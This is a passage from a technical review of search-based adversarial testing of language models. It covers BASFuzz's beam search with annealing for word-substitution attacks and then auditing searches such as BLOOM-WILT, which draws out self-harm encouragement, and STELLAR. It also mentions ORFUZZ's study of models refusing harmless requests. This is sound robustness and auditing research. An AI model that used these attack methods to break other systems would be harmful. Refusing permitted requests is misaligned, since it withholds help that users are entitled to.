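Depending on how one reads the pseudocode, BASFuzz may narrow the beam when it keeps the best text, $I^*$. After putting $I^*$ in the next beam, the program subtracts one from the width $b$. This may only reserve a place for $I^*$, but the pseudocode uses the same variable to calculate the next width, so the reduction carries over. For example, a width of 4 becomes 3, and the next update can raise it to 4 at most. On this reading, the beam grows only after a round in which the program didn't keep $I^*$, which happens less than 10% of the time.

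These details have a large effect on cost. The table shows the worst case for an input with 12 changeable words and 10 replacements for each, calculated from the printed formulas and including the ranking:

| How the program handles the width | Texts expanded per round | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds down | 2 | 243 |
| Rounds to the nearest whole number, carries the deduction over | 3 | 353 |
| Rounds to the nearest whole number, only reserves a place | 3, rising to 6 | 623 |

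The first round expands only the original in all three cases. The second row assumes that the program keeps the best text every time. If the program rounds down, the width stays at 2. Two texts with ten replacements each produce 20 candidates, whose entropy is at most 2.996, so the middle term is at most 2.9986, which rounds down to 2. In the last case, the search needs almost as many queries as a fixed beam of width 6, which uses up to 683.

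The code Xiao and colleagues released may handle these details differently from the printed pseudocode. Anyone comparing BASFuzz with another search should record the actual beam width in every round, because "2 to 6" could describe any of these three programs.

### The best text and its companions

The weighted sampling favours good candidates only slightly. A text with a BLEU of 0.2 has a weight of $e^{-0.2}$, and a text with a perfect score of 1 has a weight of $e^{-1}$. The first is only 2.2 times as likely to be drawn, even though it has almost succeeded as an attack and the second is still translated perfectly. Most candidates in a round have much closer scores, so the draw is almost uniform.

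The rule for keeping $I^*$ therefore determines most of the selection. With 20 candidates, the probability of keeping $I^*$ is between 0.905 and 0.911, so adjusting for its quality makes hardly any difference. If the program doesn't keep $I^*$ automatically, it can still draw $I^*$ from the pool. In the worked round, this raises C's chance of reaching a beam of two texts from 93% to 97%. The program also keeps $I^*$ stored outside the beam and may put it back in a later round.

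These rules produce something close to a greedy search that also keeps a few random texts. The greedy part follows the ranking, keeps the best text and usually leaves a word alone if no replacement helps. The other texts come from the rest of the pool, with little regard to their scores.

Keeping randomly chosen texts alongside $I^*$ could be useful because two replacements may work only in combination, and a search that discards the first for scoring poorly will never add the second. But any particular text is unlikely to survive the draw. With 20 candidates and a width of 2, the program keeps $I^*$ and draws one of the other 19 texts, so each has roughly a 5% chance. At width 6, it draws five of 59, which gives each about an 8% chance. Random survival is therefore most likely to help when many different texts could lead to a failure, because if only one could, the search would probably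 discard it.

The pseudocode also never empties the temporary pool of accepted candidates between rounds. Xiao and colleagues describe this pool as belonging to the current round, so they presumably start a new one each time. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could draw accepted texts from earlier rounds again, except those it had removed from the pool as the best text so far. This would rarely help in the film-review example, because the text with only word one changed is the best text after the first round, and the program usually removes it from the pool then.

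### Other ways to combine searches

Combining search methods is common outside language processing. Raidl, Puchinger and Blum note in *Metaheuristic Hybrids* that many, if not most, leading applications of general-purpose search methods to complex practical problems mix several techniques. *Approximate Muscle Guided Beam Search for Three-Index Assignment Problem* (2017) mentions two hybrids that use beam search. One combines it with nested Monte Carlo search, which judges choices by random trials. The other combines it with ant colony optimization, which learns from earlier solutions, to plan a travelling salesman's route when each stop has a time window.

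A hybrid can also run two methods side by side, with each keeping its own way of choosing what to try next. *Finding Still Lifes with Memetic/Exact Hybrid Algorithms* (2008) describes a search for dense patterns that stay unchanged in Conway's Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. Beam search builds patterns piece by piece and periodically passes promising unfinished ones to a second method, which improves a population of solutions.

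This arrangement could suit adversarial text, where every candidate is already a complete text with a score. A program could run a beam search down the ranking and then anneal from the best text it found, changing or restoring any word at each step. In the film-review example, a greedy first stage would end with all three words changed and a confidence of 0.60. Restoring one of them at random would then have a one in three chance of producing the successful text. That restoration would lower the confidence to 0.40, so the search would accept it at any temperature. This second stage would use one query per step.

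Programs for changing text more often offer the two methods as alternatives. *URET* (2023), a toolkit for robustness testing, includes both. Its beam search can use any method of ranking changes. Its simulated annealing picks changes at random and runs for a fixed time per input. Each annealing step applies a random number of changes before scoring the result, so the search can skip a poor intermediate text without having to accept it. BASFuzz can't do this because it scores the text after every word.

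*GrIPS* also keeps its beam and annealing versions separate. Like BeamAttack, its beam version lets the previous round's texts compete with the new ones.

Another option is to generate candidates randomly but select among them strictly. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model, describes an earlier attack called BEAST that works this way. BEAST extends each prompt in the beam by one token, sampled from the model's predictions, and keeps the prompts with the lowest loss. A single pass through the network scores a prompt and supplies the probabilities for its next token. BASFuzz instead takes replacements from a fixed list and uses randomness when choosing which candidates to keep.

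BASFuzz builds an annealing rule into the beam search itself, which seems unusual for text. Its algorithm doesn't appear to have a published successor yet.

### What an implementer could change

The first change is to compare each candidate with its parent:

$$\Delta L = L(I') - L(I_{parent})$$

This needs no extra queries because the program already has the parent's score, but it isn't enough by itself. When the BLEU score rises from 0.30 to 0.44, the printed second-round temperature of 0.83 still gives an 84% chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 0.05, the chance would be 6%.

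The temperature therefore needs to match the size of the BLEU differences that occur during the search. The ten candidates in the first round give an early estimate without extra work, and later rounds can refine it. If a typical unwelcome rise is 0.05, the range worked out earlier for confidence scores, from about 0.1 down to about 0.01, applies here too. Multiplying the temperature by 0.89 after every round covers that range in 20 rounds. The printed logarithmic formula could cover the same range with a starting temperature of 0.1 and a cooling factor of 3, but about three quarters of the drop would come in the first round.

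BLEU can change by much more than 0.05 on short sentences. In the nine-word contract example, one wrong word lowered it from 1 to 0.66. A temperature chosen for long sentences may therefore be too low for short ones. The program should probably estimate the temperature separately for each input, or at least for each range of lengths.

Under a stricter acceptance rule, a round might reject every candidate. The pool would then be empty, the entropy would be meaningless, and the program would have nothing to put in the beam unless it had kept $I^*$. Returning the parents to the pool prevents it from being empty. It also restores the usual behaviour of annealing, in which a rejected change leaves the search where it was. The search can then skip a word even when changing it looks helpful.

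The sampling could use its own scale $\tau$, with weights proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$. In the worked round, setting $\tau$ to 0.05 would raise C's weight from 0.28 to 0.84 and lower B's from 0.23 to 0.02. Computing the entropy from these sharper weights would also make it vary more with the scores. It would fall from 1.37 to 0.56 because C has most of the weight, but would still be 1.39 if all four candidates scored equally. The width formula would also need a term that can fall below the current width.

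The pseudocode scores every candidate in a round before checking for success, so it can make unnecessary queries. If exactly one of 20 candidates makes the model fail and the order is random, stopping at that candidate saves 9.5 queries on average. A tester who pays for each call would save the full price of those queries, but a tester who runs many candidates through a local model in one batch would save less time.

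Finally, the program should log how often it accepts candidates that are worse than the text it compares them with. Improvements always pass, so including them would make the acceptance rule look more lenient than it is. If the rate stays above 90% throughout the run, the rule is hardly affecting the search. Repeating the run with the same inputs and query budget, but accepting every candidate, would show whether the remaining rejections matter.

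## What the combination gained and cost in tests

Xiao and colleagues compared BASFuzz with other attacks and with simpler versions of itself that lacked annealing, the changing beam width or both. The comparison with the simpler versions shows more clearly what the search contributes, because the other attacks also use different replacements and rankings.

### The experiments

In the translation tests, the models translated Czech, German and Russian texts from WMT16, a public benchmark from 2016, into English. The classification tests covered sentiment in financial news (Financial Phrasebank), topics of news articles (AG's News) and sentiment in film reviews (MR). The five target models were Mistral 7B, Phi-4, InternLM2.5 20B, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B, all of which anyone can download.

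Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment six times on 1,000 randomly chosen texts and averaged the results. As before, an attack succeeded if the BLEU score was below 0.2 in translation or the label changed in classification.

The translation tests compared BASFuzz with six other methods. Three were the group's own: the earlier methods ABS and ABFS, and GreedyFuzz, a greedy search written for this comparison. The other three came from work on translation. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) introduced MORPHEUS, which imitates the mistakes of second-language speakers. It goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in order and greedily picks the inflection that harms the output most, such as "schedule" for "scheduled". VFA, from *Vision-fused Attack* (Xue, Hao and colleagues, 2024), swaps characters for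 similar-looking ones, such as the Chinese 未 and 末. Seq2Sick, as Xue and colleagues describe it, tries either to make the translation share nothing with the reference or to make it include chosen keywords.

For classification, TextFooler and PWWS took the place of these three translation attacks.

### Results against other attacks

The table gives averages over the 15 pairings of dataset and model for each task. Several are calculations from the published results.

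| Attack | Success in translation | Words changed in translation | Success in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% | 3.7% | 78.3% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% | 17.4% | – |
| ABS | 62.9% | 8.5% | 73.3% |
| ABFS | 58.7% | 6.9% | 71.2% |
| VFA | 58.5% | 4.7% | – |
| Seq2Sick | 49.6% | 5.1% | – |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% | 5.1% | 33.1% |
| TextFooler | – | – | 67.9% |
| PWWS | – | – | 66.3% |

BASFuzz had the highest success rate in all 30 pairings, though its lead over MORPHEUS ranged from 0.01 to 17.1 percentage points. In classification, Xiao and colleagues compare BASFuzz's average with TextFooler's, which gives a lead of 10.4 points, but the strongest rival was ABS, which BASFuzz led by 5.0 points.

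The 90.3% success rate in the abstract is BASFuzz's best single result in translation, for German texts and Llama 3. The abstract also reports an average saving of 2,164 seconds per success, which is relative to MORPHEUS. Compared with ABS, BASFuzz saved 160 seconds. Xiao and colleagues put the saving over MORPHEUS at 83%, which implies averages of about 2,608 seconds for MORPHEUS, 604 for ABS and 444 for BASFuzz. BASFuzz therefore took about 27% less time than ABS.

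BASFuzz's texts were also the most fluent, with an average perplexity of 115, compared with 192 for MORPHEUS. They had the fewest grammatical errors too, averaging 12.5 per text. BASFuzz changed only 3.7% of the words, so most of these errors probably came from the original inputs or from false alarms by the grammar checker.

The older attacks may have performed worse in the translation tests than they could have. Tan and colleagues designed MORPHEUS for English and tested it on translation from English to French. Xue and colleagues tested VFA on Chinese and Japanese, and it finds some of its replacements by comparing the components of Chinese characters. Seq2Sick makes its changes in the space of word vectors, so a version that uses only the target model's outputs must work differently. Xiao and colleagues say they adapted how the older attacks interact with the model and what they optimize,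 but they don't say how they adapted them to Czech, German and Russian.

The adapted MORPHEUS also seems to use unusually many queries, 591 more per success than BASFuzz. Tan and colleagues note that a word usually has fewer than five inflections, and their original program makes at most two passes through a text. Two passes through a text with 40 eligible words and four inflections each would take 320 queries.

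Robustness researchers often write their own versions of the same text changes, and small differences between these versions make results hard to compare across studies. *perturber* (2026) describes a shared tool with 68 standard text changes, built to address this problem.

The comparison with ABS is easier to interpret because the earlier test of replacement sources shows how much of the gap comes from the replacements. Against Phi-4, ABS succeeded on 49.7% of the translation inputs and BASFuzz on 69.1%. With replacements from WordNet, which ABS also uses, BASFuzz succeeded on 58.7%. So about 10 of the 19 percentage points come from the better list of replacements, and about 9 come from the search and any other differences. With BASFuzz's replacements, even plain beam search did better than ABS, succeeding on 60.3%.

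### What annealing and the changing width added

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of the search on Phi-4, keeping the replacements unchanged. Their table names each version by what it lacks, so "w/o EP" (without entropy pruning) still has annealing, and "w/o SA" (without simulated annealing) still has entropy pruning. The table below names each version by what it has. Queries and seconds are per success, and the averages are calculated from the published figures.

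| Version | Czech | German | Russian | Average | Words changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 54.7%, 156 queries | 64.1%, 304 | 62.0%, 191 | 60.3%, 217 | 8.1% | 506 |
| With annealing | 57.7%, 176 | 69.0%, 322 | 65.5%, 221 | 64.1%, 240 | 5.8% | 495 |
| With entropy pruning | 56.7%, 153 | 65.7%, 291 | 63.3%, 190 | 61.9%, 211 | 7.1% | 427 |
| With both | 64.6%, 149 | 72.7%, 287 | 69.9%, 188 | 69.1%, 208 | 3.8% | 396 |

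Annealing alone raised the success rate by 3.8 points but used 23 more queries per success, an increase of 11%. Entropy pruning alone improved both measures, raising the success rate by 1.6 points and using 5 fewer queries per success.

The two together did better than their separate effects would suggest. Adding those effects to the plain beam search results predicts a success rate of 65.7% at 235 queries, but the full version reached 69.1% at 208. Compared with plain beam search, it used 9 fewer queries and changed less than half as many words, and the second difference may matter more to a tester.

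Annealing and a wider beam could work well together, because annealing lets more varied texts through and a wider beam has room to keep them. But the printed acceptance rule rejects so few candidates that the annealing version may have differed in some other way too. For example, if it also used BASFuzz's random draw, the draw could account for some or all of the 3.8 points.

The unexplained gain could also come from the rule that usually carries the best text so far into the next round. The table has no separate row for this rule, and the description doesn't specify which versions used it. If only the full version did, the rule could account for the whole gain.

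The group's earlier results make that plausible. In the paper on ABS, Xiao and colleagues tested backtracking, a similar rule that remembers a good text. Against Llama 2 13B, plain beam search succeeded on 75.1% of classification inputs on average. Adding only the adaptive width raised this to 78.3%, adding only backtracking raised it to 84.1%, and adding both raised it to 88.5%. Backtracking alone therefore helped about three times as much as the adaptive width alone.

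The time savings are also hard to attribute to the search. Entropy pruning reduced the time per success by 16% but the number of queries by only 2%. The full version reduced the time by 22% and the queries by 4%. Plain beam search took 2.3 seconds per query and the full version 1.9, although both queried the same model. The full version may have sent more texts to the model in each batch, or the machine may have been less busy.

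Xiao and colleagues don't report the fixed beam width used in the versions without entropy pruning. BASFuzz's beam width stays between 2 and 6, so the fixed width could have been smaller or larger than its average. Without that number, readers can't tell whether changing the width during the search helped or whether the average width was just better suited to the task.

### How much could be chance

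With 1,000 inputs and a success rate of about 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For the difference between two versions, the margin is about 4.2 points on one dataset and 2.4 when averaged over three. The full version's gain of 8.7 points is well above 2.4, and annealing's gain of 3.8 is also above it, but entropy pruning's gain of 1.6 is not.

The extra gain from combining the two is 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. This estimate is less certain because it depends on four measured success rates.

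These margins assume that each version had its own sample of inputs, reused in all six runs. If each run drew a new sample, the margins would be about 60% smaller, and even the effect of entropy pruning would be distinguishable from chance. The margins would also be smaller if all versions had the same inputs. Xiao and colleagues tested for significance when comparing BASFuzz with other attacks, but not in this ablation.

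The number of inputs behind each result is also unclear. An average over six runs of exactly 1,000 inputs must be a multiple of one sixtieth of a percentage point, such as 64.600% or 64.617%, but the published Czech result is 64.601%. The most likely explanation is that the program skipped some inputs. In the ABS experiments, Xiao and colleagues skipped every text that the model misclassified before any change.

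A translation test needs a similar rule, because an input with a BLEU score below 0.2 from the start would count as a success without any search. Such inputs can be common. Xue and colleagues report average scores of only 0.16 to 0.18 for a Chinese–English translation model before any attack. BASFuzz's tests seem to have excluded them, because GreedyFuzz succeeded on just 2.4% of the German inputs against Phi-4. If it used the same criterion, no more than 2.4% of those inputs could have started below the threshold. Skipping inputs is reasonable, but the smaller sample widens the margins of error, by about a fifth if the program skipped a third of the inputs.

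### Counting the failed searches

As noted earlier, the query averages may or may not include searches that found nothing. The answer could reverse the verdict on annealing alone.

Suppose the averages cover only successful searches. A failed search has to go through all the words, so it probably takes more queries than a successful one. If each failed search takes 500 queries, the total per success, including failed searches, is 546 queries for plain beam search, 520 with annealing and 432 with both parts. Annealing alone saves queries if a failed search takes more than about 240, because fewer searches fail.

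If the averages already include the failed searches, annealing alone uses far more queries for each extra failure it finds than the full version does. On 1,000 inputs, annealing alone would find about 38 extra failures of the model and use about 23,500 more queries, or roughly 630 per extra failure. The full version would find 87 extra failures at roughly 145 queries each.

The share of words changed is weak evidence that the reported average of 208 queries includes failed searches. In a 40-word input, 3.8% is one or two words. Ranking the words takes at most 40 queries, and two rounds of replacements add about 40 more, so a successful search should take no more than about 80. But the inputs may have been longer, or the search may have left several words unchanged before it succeeded.

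### Comparisons the tests lack

GreedyFuzz's results are too low to represent greedy search fairly, so they are a poor baseline for measuring what a beam adds. Against Phi-4, GreedyFuzz succeeded on an average of 3.4% of translation inputs, compared with 60.3% for plain beam search. By contrast, in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, widening a beam from 1 to 8 never added more than 6.4 points.

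Other greedy attacks did far better than GreedyFuzz in the same experiments. MORPHEUS reached 72.4% in translation, and TextFooler and PWWS each succeeded about twice as often as GreedyFuzz in classification. In the ABS experiments on Llama 2 13B, PWWS averaged 73.3% and plain beam search averaged 75.1%.

Xiao and colleagues describe GreedyFuzz only briefly, as standard fuzz testing with a classical greedy search. GreedyFuzz may use poorer replacements, choose words without ranking them, or stop at the first word that brings no improvement. A more useful test would run BASFuzz with a beam width of 1 and the same ranking and replacements.

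The BASFuzz tests also did not include a random search with the same number of queries. The MORPHEUS experiments show why one would be useful. Tan and colleagues included a control that inflected every eligible word at random, without looking at the model's output. On a scale from 0 to 100, one English–French model's BLEU score fell from 40.8 to 27.7 with random inflections and to 17.3 with the search, so random changes alone produced 56% of the search's drop. On question answering, they produced about 30% of the drop for one version of BERT. It is unknown how many of BASFuzz's successes in translation a program would also find by trying random rewordings from the same list for 208 queries.

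The tests also omit annealing without a beam, so they can't show whether it would match the combination or do much worse.

Xiao and colleagues also excluded any attack that took more than 180 minutes per success, which ruled out the genetic and particle swarm searches. At 1.9 seconds per query, 180 minutes would allow about 5,700 queries, more than either search needed on short film reviews in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark but fewer than either needed on Yelp reviews. Xiao and colleagues could have compared all the methods without the long running times by stopping each one at the same number of queries.

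Xiao and colleagues' similar exclusion of the BERT-based attack BAE is harder to understand. They report that BAE needed more than 300 minutes per success on large language models, but when Yang and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews, BAE took only 5% longer than TextFooler, which Xiao and colleagues included in their classification tests.

### Reusing texts on another model

An adversarial text found on one model sometimes works on another, which could save a tester many queries. Xiao and colleagues measured how often this happened between Phi-4 and Llama 3 70B. Of the texts BASFuzz found against Phi-4, 87.1% also worked on Llama 3, but only 55.3% of those it found against Llama 3 worked on Phi-4. The corresponding rates were 80.1% and 38.1% for MORPHEUS, and 82.8% and 42.6% for ABS.

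The 87.1% transfer rate is slightly higher than the 86.3% BASFuzz achieved by searching against Llama 3 directly, but it is a share of the texts that had already broken Phi-4, not of all inputs. BASFuzz found such texts for 69.1% of the inputs, so only about 60% of all inputs produced a text that broke both models. A tester who relied on texts from Phi-4 would miss many of the failures that a direct search finds in Llama 3.

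The transfer test also needs Llama 3's translation scores for the original inputs, since some may already have been below 0.2. If a rewording changes the meaning of the text, even an accurate translation will differ from the reference, which would look like successful transfer.

Phi-4 was harder to break than Llama 3 in both the direct and the transfer tests, although it has a fifth as many parameters. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4's newer design and training. In their paper on ABS, however, they had suggested that larger models might be more robust, after finding that texts found on Llama 2 70B worked on the 13B version 84.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% in the other direction.

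Success rates showed no clear trend with size across the five models in BASFuzz's translation tests. The average success rate was 72% for the 7B model, 69% for Phi-4 (14B), 87% for the 20B model, 74% for the 34B model and 86% for the 70B model. The ranking of the models may also depend on the type of rewording. *perturber* cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

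### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of BASFuzz. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, call it the state of the art in this kind of testing but judge its use of queries and time to be very high. They did not run the program themselves, but quote the published figures for Phi-4 of 148 to 286 queries and 284 to 553 seconds per success.

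Their own method looks for the smallest rewording that makes a model write an incorrect program. It generates many variants of a task description without querying the target model, sorts them by their distance from the original and tests the closest first. It stops at the first failure and needs fewer than 20 queries per task. On average, replacing two or three words was enough to make a model fail.

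That is about a tenth of BASFuzz's queries, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A program fails if it gives one wrong result, while a translation counts as a failure only if it loses most of its overlap with the reference. Paul and colleagues also need about 350 seconds to query the model, generate test data and run the code. Their approach would still be useful to test against BASFuzz, because it needs no score to guide it and searches directly for a small change, whereas BASFuzz mainly searches for a lower BLEU score.

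Xiao and colleagues tested BASFuzz on five models, all from 2024, and left commercial closed models to future work. There appears to be no published test of BASFuzz on a model from 2026.

Newer models are still sensitive to changes in wording, even when no search is used to find those changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) describes tests that apply a fixed set of changes meant to preserve a prompt's meaning. On programming and mathematics problems, word-level changes lowered the scores of Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B by between 3 and 46 percentage points. The tests also covered Claude Opus 4.5, which was more robust on most benchmarks when it reasoned step by step before answering. A fixed set of changes like this would give a new test of BASFuzz a baseline that takes little compute, because it would show which failures can be found without beam search or simulated annealing.

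## Searching whole prompts when testing or auditing generative models

Word substitution starts from an existing text and leaves most of it unchanged. Even BASFuzz, which changes the instruction and the text together, can only swap words. Someone testing a car's voice assistant, or auditing a chatbot for behaviour its developers want to rule out, often has no particular text to start from. The search then has to generate a whole prompt or rewrite one completely.

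This makes the set of possible texts far larger. The earlier sentence with 12 changeable words had about 3 × 10¹² changed versions. If a program can instead add any five tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary to the end of a prompt, there are 10²⁵ possible endings. Nearly all are gibberish, so these programs usually have a second language model propose plausible text.

Scoring is also harder, because a conversation has no correct label or reference translation. If the tester can see the target model's token probabilities, the search can measure how likely the target is to give a particular reply. Otherwise it needs a judge model, a language model that rates the target's replies. The judge takes extra time and makes mistakes.

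### Beam search over a message

*BLOOM-WILT* describes an automated audit that starts from a one-sentence description of an unwanted behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. An auditor model invents 100 scenarios, plays the user in a three-turn conversation for each, and rates how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. The researchers compared several ways of bringing out the behaviour, including a beam search that adds text to the auditor's messages.

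The search starts from a message that the auditor has drafted. In each round, it extends every message in the beam with $c$ continuations of $k$ tokens, sampled from the auditor's own predictions. With $b$ messages in the beam, this gives $bc$ candidates, and the program keeps the best $b$. It scores a candidate by how likely the target is to answer with a specified reply that shows the behaviour:

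$$s(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation including the candidate message, $y$ is the specified reply, and $r$ is the number of tokens in $y$ that count. The reply already exists, so the target can score all of the reply's tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one.

The researchers settled on three messages, three continuations and five tokens per round, with $r = 150$. Once the beam is full, each round scores nine candidates. Suppose a continuation raises the score from −2.3 to −2.0. The typical probability of a token in the reply rises from 0.10 to 0.135, which makes the whole 150-token reply about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely. Its probability is still only $e^{-300}$, so the target will practically never give that exact reply. The score is useful only if other replies that show the same behaviour become more likely too. (The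 example is invented.)

Each method had the time plain sampling needed to generate eight conversations per scenario, about 50 minutes for all 100 scenarios on two graphics processors. The researchers tried up to eight messages or eight continuations, but most settings made less difference than changing the random seed. Adding text to the end of the full draft clearly worked better than rewriting the whole message. Short continuations and a high $r$ were at least as good as the alternatives across seeds.

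These are the results for encouraging self-harm, with the small open model Qwen3.5-4B as the target. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the same conversations as the first.

| Method | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight ordinary conversations | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| Beam search on the message | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| Auditor revises its strategy after each conversation | 66.2% | 55.4% |
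| Beam search on the reply | 51.3% | 45.5% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The percentages are average ratings, not shares of conversations, and an entirely appropriate reply still gets about 10%. A single ordinary conversation averaged 23.5%, so the beam search helped. But holding eight conversations and keeping the worst one worked much better in the same time.

Part of that gap arises because the best-of-eight method keeps the conversation that the first judge rated highest, so it benefits whenever that judge rates a conversation too high. Beam search produces only one conversation per scenario. With the second judge, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 11, which is still about three standard errors. The rest may come from the beam's score, which measures the probability of one specified reply rather than what the target actually answers.

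The beam search on the reply extends the target's answer instead of the message. It scores each partial answer by the probability that the judge outputs "Yes" when asked whether the answer shows the behaviour. Here too, wider beams did no better than three by three and took several times as long. Results peaked at six to eight rounds and then declined.

WILT, the researchers' own method, revises the auditor's strategy and steers the sampling of the target's replies towards the behaviour being tested. Across four small models and eight behaviours, it got higher ratings than best-of-eight sampling in 30 of the 32 pairings of model and behaviour. These results show what a model can produce, but not how often it will. In a separate test on six pairings, ordinary sampling needed 11 to 898 replies to match one steered reply.

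The text added by the beam search was also more repetitive and less grammatical than any of the target's replies. Even when such messages work, an auditor can't learn much from them about what ordinary users will encounter.

### Evolving a description of the prompt

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) searches over short descriptions of a prompt instead of its words. Each description specifies the prompt's content, its style and any disturbances, such as filler words or misheard words, and a language model then writes the prompt. Given a description that specified an Italian bar, a rating of 4 and a polite tone, the model wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

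STELLAR uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, rather than beam search or simulated annealing. It starts with 20 random descriptions, runs the resulting prompts and scores the answers. It then combines pairs of good descriptions, for example by swapping their cuisines, makes some random changes and keeps the 20 best. NSGA-II can optimize several objectives at once.

Sorokin and colleagues gave the search two hours to find unsafe answers from single models and three hours to find faults in two navigation assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW. A run makes about 1,000 tests, enough to cover up to 18% of the 5,600 possible descriptions in the safety tests but only about 0.009% of the 11.7 million in the navigation tests.

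The search found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the baselines, which included random search, and up to 4.3 times as many. Even with GPT-5 Chat, 27% of the safety tests and 24% of the navigation tests failed. An expert who had tested such systems for seven years reviewed the nine types of failure in the BMW assistant and said that two had never come up before. In one of those two, the assistant replied with technical filter settings that the driver should never see.

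The failure criterion for navigation is rather lenient, however. The program compares each venue with the request, counting the type of venue double, and reports a failure if either the match or the quality of the wording scores below 0.75. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and the assistant finds a Chinese one with the right rating. If the program divides by the total weight, the match scores (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which passes. Sorokin and colleagues use this mistake as an example of a failure, but their program would then report it only if the judge marked down the wording, for instance as only partly relevant.

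Another problem is that 200 failures may be the same fault in 200 wordings. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, added an archive of earlier failures and an objective that rewards distance from the nearest one:

$$D(A, x) = \min_{t \in A} \text{dist}(t, x)$$

Here $A$ is the archive, $x$ is the new prompt, and the distance is measured between their vectors. The new version is also evolutionary and regularly replaces some of its weakest tests with fresh ones. A greedy variant draws several random descriptions for each free place and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

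The researchers ran over a million tests, with two hours per run. To assess variety, they grouped all the failures by similarity, drew samples of equal size from each method and measured the share of groups that each sample reached. In this table, the failures are averages over models, calculated from the published results, and the percentages are the shares of groups reached.

| System | Original STELLAR | Greedy diversity version | Random search |
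|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, safety | 207 failures, 50% | 120, 58% | 77, 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136, 75% | 91, 86% | 50, 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196, 94% | 147, 99% | 125, 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90, 47% | 50, 50% | 25, 54% |

The greedy version found more varied failures than the original, but fewer of them. It reached an average of 78% of the groups across the five systems, the same as random search. On the fifth system, a BMW prototype for controlling the car, it found only slightly more failures than random search (147 versus 144). Sorokin and colleagues write that all the guided versions did significantly better on this prototype with GPT-4o, but their table lists 278 failures for the greedy version and 281 for random search.

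Comparing equal-sized samples of failures measures how varied each method's failures are, but not how many kinds of failure it finds in two hours. A tester keeps every failure, so a guided search might still find more kinds because it finds more failures overall. Counting the groups covered by all of each method's failures would test this.

Feedback from the target isn't always necessary. On the open-source car controls, a systematic method that covers combinations of four feature values found more failures on two of the three models than either diversity-guided version did.

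### Searching for kinds of change

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a model's output should respond to a change in its input. For example, adding a typo to a review should not change the sentiment the model predicts. The tester compares the outputs for the original and changed inputs, so they don't need to know the correct answer.

*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* describes a search for a small group of relations that exposes many failures at low cost. The researchers started with 240 relations and allowed combinations of up to four. They used four genetic algorithms, again a form of evolutionary search. The single-objective version minimizes

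$$f = 0.5\,(1 - \text{ASR} \times \text{Sim}) + 0.5\,C$$

where ASR is the share of texts that break the relation, Sim is the similarity of the changed text to the original, and $C$ is the number of tokens, rescaled. The similarity factor penalizes changes that make a text unreadable. In the researchers' example, a heavy change breaks the relation on 68% of texts but has a similarity of 0.11, so the product is 0.07. A lighter change with 33% and 0.87 gets 0.29.

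Each run covered 1,200 generations of 100 groups, although the settings table gives a maximum of 2,000. Each group contained at least three relations, and the program checked each relation on 50 texts. Without reusing answers, a run would need at least 18 million queries. The researchers report about 3.5 million tokens per run, so nearly all the scores must have come from stored answers. A search that writes new prompts can reuse far fewer answers, because it rarely produces the same text twice.

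The genetic algorithms beat random search in all four pairings of model and task, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Random search, as printed, picks its best group by effectiveness alone, while the genetic algorithms also reduce the number of tokens, and both count in the comparison.

The algorithm with the best scores, MOEA/D, took 13 to 19 hours per run on sentiment analysis, compared with about four to six for the others. A tester could first try three changes that kept appearing in the best groups for both models, which would take very little time and might make the search unnecessary: replacing letters with digits (as in "m33t"), adding random words, and swapping in synonyms.

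### The cost of a judge

Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in most of their tests. They list its time per answer as 1.1 to 1.4 but don't give a unit. If these are seconds, judging 1,000 answers takes about 20 minutes, a sixth of a two-hour run. They also report the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real failures with the share of real failures it flags. It was 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation.

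A judge trained for the task can be much more accurate, but it needs human labels. In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Twenty people spent a total of about 160 hours labelling 2,500 pairs of requests and answers. At judging whether the model had answered the request, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.43, while a smaller model trained on these labels reached 0.97. Zhang and colleagues report evaluating on all 2,500 pairs, most of which they also used for training, so the trained judge may do worse on new requests.

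When failures are rare, even a fairly good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are real failures, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the good answers. It then flags 16 real failures and 49 good answers.

A search can make this worse because it favours whatever the judge marks as a failure, including the judge's mistakes. STELLAR used the same model to guide the search and to decide which safety tests had failed. Random search isn't guided by the judge, so some of STELLAR's lead over it may be false alarms.

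### Testing without feedback

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a program that checks developers' claims about their models' safety. LEST starts from 97 requests that a model should refuse and rewords them at random, using seven kinds of change. It can reword the results again, but it generates every prompt before receiving any of the target's answers, so it has no feedback on which versions worked.

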